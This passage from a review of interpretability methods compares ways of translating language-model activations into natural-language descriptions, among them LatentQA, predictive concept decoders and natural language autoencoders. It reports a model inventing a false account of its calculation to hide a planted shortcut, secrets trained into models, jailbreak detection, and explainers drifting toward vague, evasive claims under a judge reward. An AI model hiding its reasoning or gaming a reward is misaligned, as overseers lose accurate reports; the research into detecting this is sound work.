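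Selecting descriptions by detection as well as generation would favor narrow descriptions less, provided that the detection test includes texts that activate the latent weakly and similar texts that don't activate it. The two scores don't have to conflict. On Llama 3.3 70B, Pepper and colleagues' adapters also beat Goodfire's labels on detection, with an F1 of 0.75 to 0.76 compared with 0.67, though the descriptions were again chosen separately for each score.

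### Training on texts with known content

Training an adapter on Pepper and colleagues' topic vectors uses no SAE labels, so the adapter can't inherit errors from them. When the researchers asked the model to explain "propagating gradients back through a neural network", four of the five descriptions of the activation mentioned backpropagation, a word that wasn't in the prompt.

The approach works less well on SAE latents. On Llama Scope's latents, the simple adapter's hit rate is close to that of the latents' own labels, but its detection F1 is only 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the labels. An explainer trained only to name topics may well give a topic for a latent that responds to punctuation or verb endings. The same tendency helped the adapter find unspoken intermediate answers such as "Plato".

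LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The answers are known from the source text, such as a system prompt, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LatentQA as a baseline in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama directly, it tended to invent a clever calculation, while LatentQA usually revealed the shortcut.

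In one case, LatentQA correctly answered that the question had contained the number. But it may only have recovered the prompt from the activations, which is also enough to answer its training questions.

Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles are trained on questions of this kind, along with classification tasks and the prediction of surrounding text. According to Pepper and colleagues, they can recover secrets that researchers have trained into a model. They are less useful for SAE latents. In the test with three people, the oracles' descriptions led to the right choice 63% of the time, about the same as the default labels. This may be because a decoder direction has no surrounding text to recover.

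### Training on what comes next

Huang and colleagues first train a Predictive Concept Decoder on ordinary text instead of written answers. They split each passage into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, and an encoder reduces Llama's activation at each token of the middle part to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable update, predicts the third part from those concepts alone. They train the encoder and decoder together on this task, then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user.

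With at least 36 million tokens of this pretraining, the decoder answered questions about unseen user attributes about as well as LatentQA, which receives the full activations. The decoder was also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the instructions were part of a dream, it recognised the harmful content in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. But on another kind of jailbreak, removing the restriction to 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's recognition rate, so the concepts had left out important information.

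Training does little to make the encoder pass on information that doesn't help predict the next 16 tokens. More data may not solve this. The concepts' interpretability scores began to level off after about 100 million tokens, and the scores of SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them.

Checking a decoder's answer can also depend on automatic labels. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues support the decoder's answer with a concept that was highly active in 48 of 50 cases. Its automatic label covers "tokens like '.'" as well as legal contexts and references to future events. A concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any prompt, so its activity is weak evidence of legal reasoning unless it is active much less often on harmless requests.

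### Training on reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no labelling step at all. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it, an English description takes the place of the SAE's learned dictionary. One language model, the verbalizer *V*, turns an activation **h** into a description *z*. A second one, the reconstructor *R*, receives only the description and has to reproduce the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

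$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot\mid\mathbf{h})$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first finetune it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this step and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. The verbalizer still uses the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings at the end of training, much as adapters trained on capitalised labels wrote in capitals. Replacing SAE labels therefore doesn't prevent a model from inheriting the style of its first training texts.

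The NLA's descriptions have helped in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

NLAs introduce a new error, which is invented detail. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, possibly because a false detail related to the text can still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting false claims related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, and deleting true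 claims harmed it most, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual errors. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to make fewer false claims. They trained the NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then for another 50 with an extra reward from a judge that checked claims against the text. Claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs became less likely to describe concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. With the extra reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. The judge can only check claims about the text, so errors about the model's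 reasoning remain.

They also found that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book excerpt was written. The objective doesn't specifically reward an account of the model's reasoning, since repeating the original text word for word would also allow good reconstruction.

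NLAs can nevertheless reveal information that the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information that Qwen failed to report.

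### Comparing the remedies

No published experiment compares all of these methods on the same vectors. The resources each method needs are also hard to compare, because researchers report them in different units.

| Remedy | Error removed | Error left or added | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Meng and colleagues) | Many vague labels and labels for patternless latents | Errors that strong activations don't reveal, and no training on unclear latents | A judge reads up to 12 texts per latent, and most labels may be lost |
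| Preference training on activations (He and colleagues) | Many descriptions that fail to activate the latent | Narrow descriptions, keyword lists, and errors shared by all candidates | About ten hours on one A100 for an 8B or 9B model |
| Topic vectors (Pepper and colleagues) | Errors from SAE labels | A tendency to name topics | Several written descriptions for each of about 50,000 topics |
| LatentQA and Activation Oracles | Errors from SAE labels, if the training data contains none | Answers recovered from the source text | Questions with known answers |
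| Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang and colleagues) | Errors from SAE labels in the decoder's training | Loss of information that doesn't help prediction, and labelling errors when people inspect the concepts | 72 million tokens of text for the main model, plus question training |
| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Errors from SAE labels | Invented details, and a style inherited from the first summaries | Reinforcement learning with two language models, and long descriptions for every activation |
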